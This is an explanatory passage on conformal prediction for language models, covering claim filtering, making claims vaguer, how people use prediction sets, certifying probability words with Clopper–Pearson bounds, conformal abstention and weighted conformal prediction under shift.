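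In the original experiments, Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to write the answers, split them into claims, score the claims and merge those that were kept. They took 50 questions from each of three datasets and checked the claims by hand. The most useful score counted how many of five other answers to the same question also contained the claim. For biographies, filtering raised the share of answers without a false claim from about a quarter to about 80%, but removed about half the claims. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims. On maths problems, it produced a similar gain while removing only about a tenth. Over 1,000 random splits of the questions, with 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, the results matched the targets on average, with a standard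 deviation of about 9 percentage points. Random splits don't test the filter under distribution shift, which later researchers did.

The filtered text does not show where anything was deleted. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people and added that it could not tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer described only the blues singer Sleepy John Estes. Everything in it was true, but it no longer told the reader that the name was ambiguous. In a maths problem about adding three powers of *i*, the filter kept correct steps for two of them and removed the incorrect total, so the question went unanswered.

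Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, argue that we should expect incomplete answers when a filter deletes claims that depend on one another. Using a language model to smooth over the gaps can bring back false claims. Their method calibrates which complete answers the system may give, without editing the text. The model writes 20 answers. For each one, a second model estimates how likely each claim is to be true, assuming the earlier claims are true, and the method multiplies these estimates. The system then picks at random from the answers whose product is above a threshold, with a refusal as one of the options. The refusal starts with a weight of 10%, and the 20 answers share the other 90%. The system therefore refuses 10% of the time if all 20 answers pass and 53% of the time if only two do.

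Emmenegger and colleagues compared the new method with claim deletion on biographies and maths problems, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and both methods met their targets. On the maths problems, claim deletion left a very high share of solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%. Among the answers the new method gave, the share of complete solutions rose with the target. On biographies, the new method's answers lost less quality at high targets in GPT-5.4's ratings, but claim deletion scored higher once refusals were counted. A language model's ratings are weak evidence of what readers would prefer, as Emmenegger and colleagues acknowledge.

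Refusals also affect what the system can truthfully say about an answer. Both methods count a refusal as free of false claims. If a system refuses 40 of 100 questions and 90 of its 100 outputs contain no false claims, only 50 of its 60 answers (83%) are free of false claims. "There is a 90% chance that everything in this answer is true" would overstate the guarantee, which covers answers and refusals together.

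### Saying something vaguer

Deleting claims works when an answer contains many, but a question such as "When was she born?" calls for only one, and deleting it leaves no answer. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* instead replaces the claim with a vaguer one that is more likely to be true. The method follows five steps for each question.

**Sampling.** A language model answers the question 100 times. In the experiments, this was the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

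The method groups the 100 answers by meaning. A stronger model, GPT-4o, lists the distinct answers, and the method then assigns each of the 100 to the closest one and counts each group. If asked when Brexit happened, the small model might answer "2020" 45 times, "2016" 30 times and "2019" 25 times.

**Building nested sets.** The smallest set contains only the most common answer. The method then keeps adding groups until the set accounts for at least 20 of the 100 answers, then 30, and so on up to 100. It adds the answers closest in meaning to those already in the set, not the most common ones. In the Brexit example, the method would add 2019 before 2016, because a set with 2019 and 2020 is easier to describe than one with 2016 and 2020.

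**Writing a sentence for each set.** GPT-4o writes a claim that fits all the answers in the set and none of the others. If the question is who is the best footballer of all time, and the set contains Pelé, Maradona and Messi but not Ronaldo, Zidane or Cruyff, the claim could be that he comes from South America. The prompt presents the answers as the beliefs of a person who may be mistaken. Without this framing, GPT-4o tended to ignore answers it recognised as false, so its sentence no longer described the set.

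The developer uses Learn-Then-Test to choose the remaining setting, λ, which is the number of the 100 answers that a set must account for. For each value of λ, the developer checks how often the resulting sentences are wrong on the calibration questions, and keeps the values that pass the test.

The guarantee is

P( error rate of the sentences ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α

In this formula, ε is the tolerated error rate, and α is the probability that an unlucky draw of calibration questions leads the developer to approve a value of λ with an error rate above ε. With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the developer could say, "We are 95% confident that at most 20% of these sentences are wrong." Neither number is the probability that a particular sentence is true.

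The researchers tested the method on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions selected to be hard for GPT-4. They split the questions randomly into equal halves for calibration and testing, with the same mix of answer types in each half. They did the same with 4,289 questions from Natural Questions. In both tests, the share of correct sentences rose as the sentences became vaguer, and it stayed within the guaranteed range. On SimpleQA, the share was close to the lower limit of that range, so the method had not made the sentences much vaguer than the guarantee required. The random splits made the calibration and test questions exchangeable, so these results show only that the method works without shift.

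The SimpleQA guarantees were also loose. The researchers set ε at values from 0.55 to 0.95. Read as an error rate, even the lowest value allows 55 wrong sentences in 100, far more than "90% sure" would suggest. They report that a small model's vaguer answers were correct more often than GPT-4o's, which scored 38.2%. The two scores measure different things, because the researchers had changed the grading instructions to count very general answers as correct. For example, the grader accepts "Something" when the right answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" for the author of *The Great Gatsby*.

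The researchers also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to rewrite claims by itself, using 3,770 examples from the two datasets, and applied it to claims from biographies. They instructed the model how confident to be, from "guess" to "certain". As the instructed confidence rose, a larger share of the rewritten claims was true, although the training examples included no biographies. The model without this training followed the instruction less reliably. Making claims vaguer when confidence is low therefore carried over, at least in part, to a new kind of text, but the guarantee did not, because the researchers had calibrated neither the new rewriter nor its confidence levels on biographies.

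The rewritten claims show what the extra accuracy costs.

| Original claim | "Somewhat confident" | "Confident" |
|---|---|---|
| The United States was founded on July 4th, 1776. | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994. | He was born in 1994. | He was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". |
| Carl Rackemann played 10 One-Day Internationals (cricket matches). | The number could be anything from 0 to 143. | The number is a positive integer. |
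| Tadashi Imai died in 1999. | He died between the 1960s and 2000. | The date is uncertain or not known. |

The rewriter kept the well-known date, so it did not make everything equally vague. But at the higher confidence level, the sentence about Díaz gives the reader almost no information. Describing the number of matches Rackemann played as a positive integer is also uninformative, because that is true of anyone who has played. A system could reach any accuracy target with sentences this vague, so an error rate is informative only alongside a measure of how much detail remains.

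### How much detail vaguer wording keeps

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measures how informative a claim is by estimating how far it narrows down the possibilities. "Born in London", for example, is informative to the extent that few people were born there. For each doubtful claim, the system prompts the model for several increasingly vague versions and its confidence in each, then uses the most specific version whose confidence is above a chosen threshold. The paper gives the example of a 2023 demonstration in which an answer from Google's chatbot Bard contained the false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The claim that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets would have been true and still informative.

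Goren and colleagues found that making claims vaguer consistently gave a better balance between errors and retained information than deleting them, across five language models and two collections of long factual answers. They report an improvement of up to 36% on a summary measure of that balance.

The advantage was smaller in a test with a stronger model. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer all 2,280 prompts of LongFact, a benchmark for long factual answers, and extracted 11,705 claims. They compared several ways of editing the same answers. Their measure of detail gives each claim 1 point in its original form, 0.6 in a vaguer form and 0 if the system omits it.

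| Editing rule | Claims in the output | Share supported by evidence | Detail kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.30% | 100% |
| Refuse doubtful answers entirely | 7,365 | 98.25% | 62.9% |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.77% | 92.5% |
| Make vaguer or delete, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.34% | 86.3% |
| Make vaguer or delete, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 98.65% | 93.8% |

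Refusing whole answers lost more than a third of the detail and was no more accurate than deletion. Using calibrated thresholds to make claims vaguer kept slightly more detail than deletion at nearly the same accuracy. The counts in the table imply that this method made only about 260 claims vaguer, roughly 2% of the total, so it had little opportunity to outperform deletion. The choice between deletion and vagueness affects few claims when most of a model's claims are already true.

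Huang and colleagues describe their calibration as a conservative rule rather than a full conformal guarantee. For each pair of thresholds, they computed an upper confidence bound on the share of unsupported claims and discarded the pair if the bound was 10% or more. But they then chose the best remaining pair using the same calibration data, without Learn-Then-Test's correction for repeated testing. The 10% limit was also fairly easy to meet, since only 7.7% of the claims in the unedited drafts were unsupported.

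### Whether the sentence covers the same outcomes as the set

A conformal guarantee for a set supports a sentence only if the sentence is true whenever the set contains the correct answer. "It is A or B" always meets this condition for the set {A, B}. A sentence written by a language model may not, because it may describe something other than the set.

A sentence can cover more outcomes than the prediction set it describes. If the set contains Pelé, Maradona and Messi, "He comes from South America" is true of all three, but also of thousands of other footballers. The extra outcomes cannot make the sentence less likely to be true, but they do make it less informative.

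A sentence can also leave out something that the set contains, which is a more serious problem. Suppose the sets contain the correct answer 90% of the time, but the writer's sentence excludes it in 4% of those cases. Then only 86.4% of the sentences are true. In other cases, the sentence makes a different claim from the original. The sentence about Díaz doesn't follow from the date it replaced, because nothing about 8 May makes it an unusual birthday. The statement that the date of Imai's death is "not specifically known" is about the records rather than when he died, and it is false if the date is recorded somewhere.

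Each sentence in the series should follow from the more specific one before it. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* proves that a vaguer sentence always corresponds to a larger set if the sentences describe their sets exactly. But the method generates the sentences with a prompt, and the paper acknowledges that a prompt can't ensure exact descriptions. A later sentence could therefore be false even though an earlier, more specific one was true.

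This is why they use Learn-Then-Test, which does not need the error rate to fall steadily from one level to the next. It also tests the finished sentences rather than the sets behind them. If the writer excludes the correct answer in 4% of cases, those sentences count as errors during calibration, and the method has to choose a vaguer level. The guarantee then applies to the text that the user reads, even if that text describes the set imperfectly.

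Conformal factuality could have the same protection if the merged text were checked at every possible threshold, as Mohri and Hashimoto's general algorithm requires. To save work, they check each claim once and assume that merging neither adds nor removes claims. If GPT-4 makes up a connection between two claims while merging them, the guarantee doesn't cover it. They suggest showing the list of claims next to the text so that users can compare the two.

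Calibration on finished text cannot make up for lenient grading. If the grader accepts an answer as vague as "Something", a low error rate may only mean that the sentences contain very little information. If another step later changes the text, for example by translating or shortening it, the calibration no longer applies and the developer has to calibrate again on the new output.

### How people use prediction sets

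Even an accurate sentence is useful only if people can act on it. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial of whether prediction sets help people choose the right answer. The 450 paid participants each did one of three tasks: identifying everyday objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion expressed in an online comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Each task had either 10 or 20 possible labels.

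For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most probable labels, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers matched the coverage of the conformal sets to that of the three-label lists and told participants this coverage. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average accuracies divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

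| Task | Average size of conformal set | Conformal sets compared with no help | Conformal sets compared with three-label lists | Accuracy of the model's top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 1.68 | *d* = 0.8 | *d* = 0.5 | 83.3% |
| Emotions in comments | 2.49 | *d* = 1.0 | *d* = 0.4 | 67.2% |
| Types of name | 1.82 | *d* = 1.0 | *d* = 0.7 | 91.1% |

People were more accurate with conformal sets than without help or with three labels, and all six differences were statistically significant. The conformal sets had no consistent effect on speed. They helped most when they contained a single label. When the emotion task was repeated with a procedure that produced larger sets, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, mainly because fewer sets had only one label.

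Conformal sets may have helped because they were smaller on average than the three-label lists, or because their size showed people how uncertain the model was. The trial can't fully separate these explanations. Participants seemed to pay attention to the stated coverage. In the emotion task, they were told that 92% of the sets contained the right label, and they chose a label from the set 92% of the time. With three-label lists of the same coverage, they did so 94% of the time.

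The prediction sets improved people's judgment, but on two of the three tasks the model's top label was still correct more often than the people who saw the sets. In the emotion task, the top label was correct 67.2% of the time and the participants 59.1%. These participants would have done better to choose the top label every time, but Cresswell and colleagues did not show them which label it was.

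This is close to the main objection to prediction sets in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025). A rational person who has a calibrated probability for each outcome, and no information beyond the model's, should choose the action with the best expected result. But a prediction set does not indicate which of its members are more credible, so there is no single best way to use it.

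Hullman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three possible outcomes, which we can think of as medical conditions. Half of all patients have A, a third B and a sixth C. For one patient, a procedure with 95% coverage returns the set {B, C}. A doctor who relies on the usual frequencies might divide the 95% between B and C in a ratio of two to one, which gives B about 63% and C about 32%. A doctor who ignores the frequencies might give each 50%. Neither calculation follows from the guarantee, because both doctors treat marginal coverage as if it described this patient. Hullman and colleagues also found that some applied papers make the same mistake when they describe ordinary conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty.

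People also differ in how they use sets. In earlier studies that Hullman and colleagues review, some participants chose an answer first and then checked whether it was in the set. Others looked at the set first and considered only its members. Clinicians said they would use a set to rule out dangerous conditions before giving a drug. The statement "It is B or C" can therefore lead different readers to different decisions.

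A prediction set gives a very cautious person enough information to choose an action. Kiyani and colleagues proved in 2025 that someone who wants to limit the worst outcome, and knows only the set and its coverage, should choose the action whose worst result across the set's members is least bad. If a set contains melanoma and psoriasis, a doctor following this rule would order further tests, because mistaking melanoma for psoriasis is worse than the reverse. Accuracy, which Cresswell and colleagues measured, counts both mistakes equally, so it can't show whether sets help with such decisions.

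Calibrated probabilities have a weakness too. A doctor who has examined the patient may know things the model doesn't, and a probability that is correct given the model's information can be wrong given the doctor's. A set at least leaves the doctor free to choose between its members. But for someone with nothing else to go on, "It is probably B, but it could be C" is more useful than "It is B or C". The coverage guarantee supports only the list, so the developer would need separate evidence for "probably".

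## Can a word such as "likely" carry a guaranteed error rate?

A developer can gather that evidence by counting how often the system's answers to calibration questions are right when it would have attached a given word to them. This count varies with the questions drawn, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy by itself, but an exact statistical bound can account for the variation. The developer decides in advance the accuracy each word requires, and the system uses a word only where the bound reaches that level.

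### Building a phrase on counted errors

The construction needs one answer per question and a confidence score for that answer. The score could be the probability the model assigns to the answer, a confidence level it generates as text, or how often it gives the same answer when the question is repeated. The developer then takes four steps.

1. Divide the range of scores into bands before checking which answers are right.
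2. Count the errors among the calibration answers in each band.
3. Compute a lower bound on each band's true accuracy.
4. Give each band the strongest phrase whose promised accuracy does not exceed the bound. If no phrase qualifies, the system says that it doesn't know.

The Clopper–Pearson bound suits the third step because it uses the binomial distribution directly and is valid for any number of answers. For each possible true accuracy, the developer calculates how often it would produce a result at least as good as the observed one. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, the developer rules that accuracy out. The bound is the lowest accuracy that remains. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, states the same bound in terms of errors. If *k* of the *n* answers in a band are wrong, then with probability at least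 1 − δ

true error rate ≤ BetaInv(1 − δ; *k* + 1, *n* − *k*)

where BetaInv is a quantile of the Beta distribution and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails.

Suppose that 186 of the 200 calibration answers in a band are right, which is 93%. If the true accuracy were only 90%, a result at least this good would still occur about 9% of the time, so the developer can't rule out 90%. The lower bound on the true accuracy at 95% confidence is about 89%, so the system may not say "at least 90%". It could have said so if 188 answers had been right.

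This calculation covers a single band. A developer who accepts a 5% risk in each of five bands could face a risk of up to 25% that at least one phrase overstates its band's accuracy. Accepting a 1% risk in each band keeps the total at 5% or less. The bound for the band with 186 right answers then drops to 88%, and the band would need 190 right answers to qualify for "at least 90%".

The table gives an invented example with five bands of 200 answers. The developer promises 90% accuracy for "almost certainly", 80% for "very likely" and 65% for "likely".

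| Confidence score | Right answers out of 200 | Lower bound on accuracy | Strongest phrase allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1 | 193 | 92% | "Almost certainly" |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 186 | 88% | "Very likely" |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 170 | 78% | "Likely" |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 150 | 67% | "Likely" |
| Below 0.50 | 104 | 44% | None |

With more data, the second band could qualify for the stronger phrase. If 930 of 1,000 answers were right, the observed accuracy would still be 93%, but the bound would rise to 91%. A band with fewer than 44 answers can't qualify for "almost certainly" even if every answer is right, because a system with 90% accuracy would get 43 out of 43 right slightly more than 1% of the time.

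The developer has to fix the bands before looking at the errors because a search for good bands can pick ones that had few errors by chance. Suppose the system is right 89% of the time at every score. A band of 50 answers passes the 95% test for "at least 90%" if it has at most one error, which happens about 2% of the time. A developer who cuts 1,000 answers into 20 such bands has a 35% chance of finding at least one that passes. The bound is valid again if the developer divides the test's 5% error probability among all the bands considered, or chooses the bands on one half of the data and counts the errors on the other.

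With these precautions, the developer can say, "We are 95% confident that every phrase is right at least as often as promised." Like Learn-Then-Test, the bound requires independent draws from one distribution. It also applies only to average accuracy across the band, so "very likely" could be less reliable for obscure topics than for familiar ones with the same score.

### A rate for labelled answers

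A phrase's guarantee applies only to the answers that carry the phrase, whereas coverage applies to the prediction sets for all questions. In the earlier example with exactly 90% coverage, 510 of the 600 single answers (85%) were right. If those were calibration results, the lower bound on the accuracy of single answers would be 82%, enough for "very likely" but not for "almost certainly".

The phrase guarantee resembles probability calibration, but it sets only a minimum accuracy for each phrase. A developer could attach "likely" to answers that are right 99% of the time and still meet the guarantee of at least 65%. An upper bound on each band's accuracy, computed in the same way, would prevent such understatement but use up more of the error budget.

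### Conformal alignment

A developer can also aim to control errors across a batch of new answers instead of within a fixed band of scores. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) presents a method that selects answers to trust and limits the expected share of wrong ones among them. The paper uses "alignment" to mean that an output meets a chosen standard, such as agreement with a reference answer.

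The method uses part of the labelled data to train a predictor of whether an answer is right, and keeps the rest for calibration. It then gives each new answer a p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

A small p-value means that few wrong answers look this good. To choose among the *m* new answers, the method applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for many simultaneous tests. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most α*k*/*m*, then selects the *k* answers with the smallest p-values.

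Suppose there are 499 calibration answers and 100 new ones, and α is 10%. At some cut-off, 40 new answers and 19 wrong calibration answers score high enough. The lowest-scoring of the 40 then has a p-value of at most 20/500, or 0.04. The limit is 0.1 × 40/100, also 0.04, so the method can select all 40. In effect, it estimates that about four of the 100 new answers are both wrong and above the cut-off, which is 10% of the 40.

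Gui and colleagues proved that their method keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of errors among the answers it selects, at or below a target α if the cases are exchangeable. In tests on TriviaQA, the average error share over 500 runs stayed within every target. With a 5% target, the method selected about half of the correct answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat, but almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. A simpler rule of trusting any answer the model gave a 95% probability of being true exceeded the 5% target because the models were overconfident. A few hundred labelled examples were enough for the method to work well on both trivia and chest X-ray reports.

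The false discovery rate is an average over batches, and a batch with no selected answers counts as having no errors. If a method selects nothing from nine batches in ten and one wrong answer from the tenth, its false discovery rate is 10% even though every answer it selects is wrong. One could instead divide the expected number of wrong selections by the expected number of selections. But as Gui and colleagues note, no method can control this ratio when all the model's answers are wrong, because every selection would be an error. The difference between the two measures matters less for large batches, where the method nearly always selects something.

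### Conformal abstention

A chatbot usually answers one question at a time, so the batch size is one. Conformal alignment then selects the answer if its p-value is at most α, and the false discovery rate becomes the probability that the system selects an answer *and* the answer is wrong. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) limits the same joint probability by having the system output "I don't know" when its score is below a threshold.

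They choose the lowest threshold at which

(number of wrong answers the system would give on the calibration questions + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration questions and α = 10%, the system may answer at most nine of them wrongly. To compute the score, Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023, produced ten further answers to each question and judged how many matched the first. The reported error rate stayed within the limit. On a dataset with long answers, the method refused less often than one based on the model's probabilities, and on TriviaQA the two performed similarly.

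They also measured how often the automatic judge was wrong. On 100 long answers that they checked by hand, a common measure of word overlap misjudged 45, and a prompt to the language model misjudged four. To account for wrongly approved answers, they add an allowance to the measured error rate. For the long answers, this allowance was 5 percentage points.

A limit on the joint probability has the same weakness as a filter that counts refusals as free of false claims: the answers that the system does give can be wrong more often than α suggests. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that the error rate among the answers given is more useful, since everyone can see whether the system answered. They obtain it from Bayes' rule:

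P(right | answered) = P(answered | right) × P(right) / P(answered)

If a model is right on 60% of questions, and the system answers half of all questions, including 75% of those the model gets right, then 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 90% of the answers given are right. Conformal thresholds bound the first and last terms. For the middle term, the model's overall accuracy, the formula uses the share of right answers in the calibration set as if it were the true value, which leaves out some of the sampling error that a Clopper–Pearson bound includes. Across six datasets, 75% of the answers given were right on average, so a system of this kind could say "likely" but not "almost certainly".

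Even a perfect confidence score would not remove the need to refuse. Suppose that a model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the developer wants a share of at most α among the answers given. If the system declines a share *d* of the questions, all of them ones it would get wrong, the remaining error rate is (μ − *d*)/(1 − *d*). Keeping this at or below α requires

*d* ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

If a system would get 30% of all questions wrong, and at most 10% of the answers it gives may be wrong, it must decline at least 22% of questions. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites Kotte for this minimum, which applies to all methods without assumptions about the data. Because real scores are imperfect, the system must decline more questions than this.

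### Certified deferral with small language models

Shen tested whether a model's stated confidence can support such a guarantee. Eleven open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions from two datasets: ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, in which common misconceptions point towards wrong options. Each model gave a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The system would answer if the confidence reached a threshold and otherwise defer to a human. Shen used 200 questions from each dataset for calibration, which left 1,271 from ARC-Challenge and 617 from TruthfulQA for testing.

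Before running the models, Shen found that his version of TruthfulQA listed the correct option first in all 817 questions, so he shuffled the options. A program that always chose A would have scored 100% before the shuffle and 24.8% after it. Without the shuffle, the procedure could have certified a model because it preferred the letter A.

The stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. For every model and task, the median was between 80% and 100%, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Shen corrected the numbers with Platt scaling, which turns a stated confidence *c* into

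σ( *a* · log(*c* / (1 − *c*)) + *b* )

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. The calibration data determine *a* and *b*. For the smallest Gemma model on ARC, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 69 percentage points to 3.

Temperature scaling, a more common correction, has no *b* and only divides the logarithm by a constant. Shen proved that it must fail for some models. If a model's stated confidence is always above 50%, the logarithm is always positive, and dividing it by a positive constant keeps the corrected confidence above 50%. Such a model will remain overconfident by at least 27.6 points on average if it is right 22.4% of the time. The smallest Qwen model had this accuracy on TruthfulQA, and its gap after temperature scaling was 28.3 points. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and task, the best constant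 was at the limit of the search range, and the remaining gap was 0.2 to 3 points above the theoretical minimum.

Platt scaling also has a limit. Shen proved that a correction that preserves the order of the confidences cannot improve the choice of which questions to answer, because for any share of questions answered, the system answers the same ones and makes the same errors. Stated confidence did not separate right from wrong answers well in any of the models. A random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one only 47% to 66% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

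Shen then looked for thresholds at which the Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate was no higher than 20%, dividing a 5% risk among all the candidates. Only three of the 22 combinations had such a threshold, and none did when the limit was 10%. At the 20% limit, Qwen2.5-14B could answer 99.8% of test questions on ARC, with an actual error rate of 8.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B could answer 93.3%, with 10.8% errors. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B could answer 43.6%, with 14.2% errors.

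The small calibration sets explain much of this. With about 20 candidate thresholds, each is allowed only a 0.25% risk of being wrongly accepted. A system that answers all 200 calibration questions can therefore make at most 24 errors to meet the 20% limit, and eight to meet the 10% limit. Even the best model was wrong on about 8% of ARC test questions, or 16 in 200. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of them correctly but didn't qualify at 20%, because qualification depends on errors in the calibration set and the number of thresholds tried, not on later performance. A stronger current model would qualify more often, but a developer would still need several hundred labelled questions to guarantee a low error rate.

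The thresholds also failed to transfer between tasks. When Shen applied thresholds that had met the 20% limit on ARC to TruthfulQA, all five models he tested exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Correcting the confidences separately for each task brought Gemma3-12B from 12.6 points over the limit to 0.9, but Llama3.1-8B remained about 30 points over. As the theorem on ordering implies, this correction cannot help if the model doesn't state higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A developer who certifies a phrase on science questions therefore learns little about its error rate on questions designed to exploit misconceptions.

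### The numbers people attach to probability words

Even on familiar questions, a certified "likely" can mislead if listeners hear a higher rate than the developer promised. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes a similar misunderstanding over a 1951 American intelligence report, which called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65/35 in favour of an attack, but an official who read the report had assumed they were much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, their odds ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

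Kent responded with a scale in which "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. Some colleagues objected that this made language seem falsely precise, and he gave up on printing the scale in every report. Other organisations have since adopted similar scales, but their ranges differ, as *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows for three of them. The table compares those three scales with Kent's and with survey medians from *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022).

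| Scale | "Likely" | "Very likely" or "highly likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Kent | 63–87% | 87–99% |
| Survey respondents (median) | 70% | 90% |
| IPCC, the UN climate panel | 66–100% | 90–100% |
| European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% | 90–95% |
| NATO | 60–90% | Over 90% |

Official definitions have limited influence on readers. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probabilities that the authors intended. In all 25 samples, their estimates were closer to 50% than the official meanings were. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers departed further from the panel's definitions than British readers did, and varied more among themselves.

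Underestimating the rate behind a chatbot's wording is usually less harmful than overestimating it. If a system certifies "very likely" at 90% and the user takes it to mean 75%, the user may check an answer unnecessarily. But the developer in the invented example promised only 65% for "likely", and at least half of the survey respondents would take the word to mean 70% or more. Raising the promise to 80% would put it above what most people probably understand by "likely", but neither of the bands labelled "likely" would then qualify, since their bounds are 78% and 67%.

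### When a language model chooses or reads the word

In the band construction, a fixed table assigns the phrases, so the model's understanding of "likely" makes no difference. It does matter if the model chooses the word itself, or if another model reads the phrase and acts on it. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven expressions and compared the results with a summary of 20 studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, but gave most of them higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", to which the models gave about 51% and people about 37%. A person reading a model's hedge will therefore tend to infer a lower probability than the model would give it.

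The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked separately what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answer was off by 4.5 points on average. Llama3-8B's was off by 27.7 points, worse than the 25 points expected from always answering "50". Using a weak model to convert a certified rate to a word and back could therefore lose most of the information. These tests used isolated words and one set of prompts, so the differences could be larger or smaller in real conversations.

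### Printing the number beside the word

The simplest way to reduce misunderstanding is to print the intended range next to the word. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized experiment that tested this with 924 people, using sentences from American intelligence reports. The official standard for these reports defines "likely" as 55–80%. Participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability they thought the authors meant. The researchers measured agreement by dividing the overlap between each participant's range and the official range by the total span of the two.

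| Presentation | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 59% |
| Word with a link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Word with a definition that appears under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| Word with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Links and pop-up definitions helped little, partly because only about half of the participants used them. Printing the range also reduced the spread of best estimates, especially for "very likely" and "very unlikely". An overlap of 66% can be consistent with accepting the printed range, because the measure penalises narrower ranges. Someone who read "likely (55–80%)" as 60–75% would score only 60%. Still, 18% of best estimates fell outside the printed range, so some readers apparently relied on the word or their own views instead of the printed numbers.

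A numerical range may make the word unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, compared words, numerical ranges and the two combined in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numerical ranges led to better agreement with the official meanings than words alone, and adding words to the ranges did not improve agreement.

Printing the number also lets a chatbot's developer state what they have certified, as in "very likely (at least 80% of answers with this label are right)". People in the experiments judged what probability the authors meant for a single event. The experiments did not test whether readers would take such a percentage as the rate for all answers with the label or as the chance that this particular answer is right.

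## Which guarantees survive when the mix of questions changes?

Any percentage a developer shows beside an answer applies to the mix of questions in the calibration set, so it can be wrong when users ask a larger share of hard questions. Suppose a developer calibrates on 800 easy and 200 hard questions with a target of 90%, and the prediction sets contain the correct answer for 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones. If 80% of users' questions are hard, coverage drops from 90% to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%.

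A developer who had set separate thresholds for easy and hard questions would not need to change them when the mix changed, because coverage would be 90% within each type and therefore 90% for any mix of the two. The conditional method of Gibbs and colleagues extends this protection to every shift whose density ratio belongs to a chosen family of functions. The density ratio is how much more common each question is in use than in calibration. When *f* in their equation is this ratio, coverage in the new mix is exactly 1 − α. But the developer has to choose the groups or functions before the shift happens.

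### Weighted conformal prediction

The developer can still restore coverage with a single threshold after learning how the mix has changed. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration question by its density ratio, which here is the share of that type of question in use divided by its share in the calibration set. Easy questions make up 80% of the calibration set and 20% of use, so each gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Each hard question gets 0.8/0.2 = 4.

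The rank argument needs only one change. Hard questions are more common in use than in calibration, so the *n* + 1 scores are no longer equally likely to belong to the new question. Suppose we draw one question from calibration and one from use. The probability of drawing an easy question from calibration and a hard one from use is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If one question is easy and the other hard, the odds are therefore 16 to 1 that the hard one is new. This is the ratio of their weights, 4 to 0.25.

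In general, if *w*(*x*) is the weight of the new question, the new score takes the place of the *i*-th calibration score with probability

*pᵢ* = *w*(*xᵢ*) / ( *w*(*x*₁) + … + *w*(*xₙ*) + *w*(*x*) )

The threshold is the smallest score at which these probabilities add up to at least 1 − α, here 90%. The new question's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite, and its weight never counts toward the 90%.

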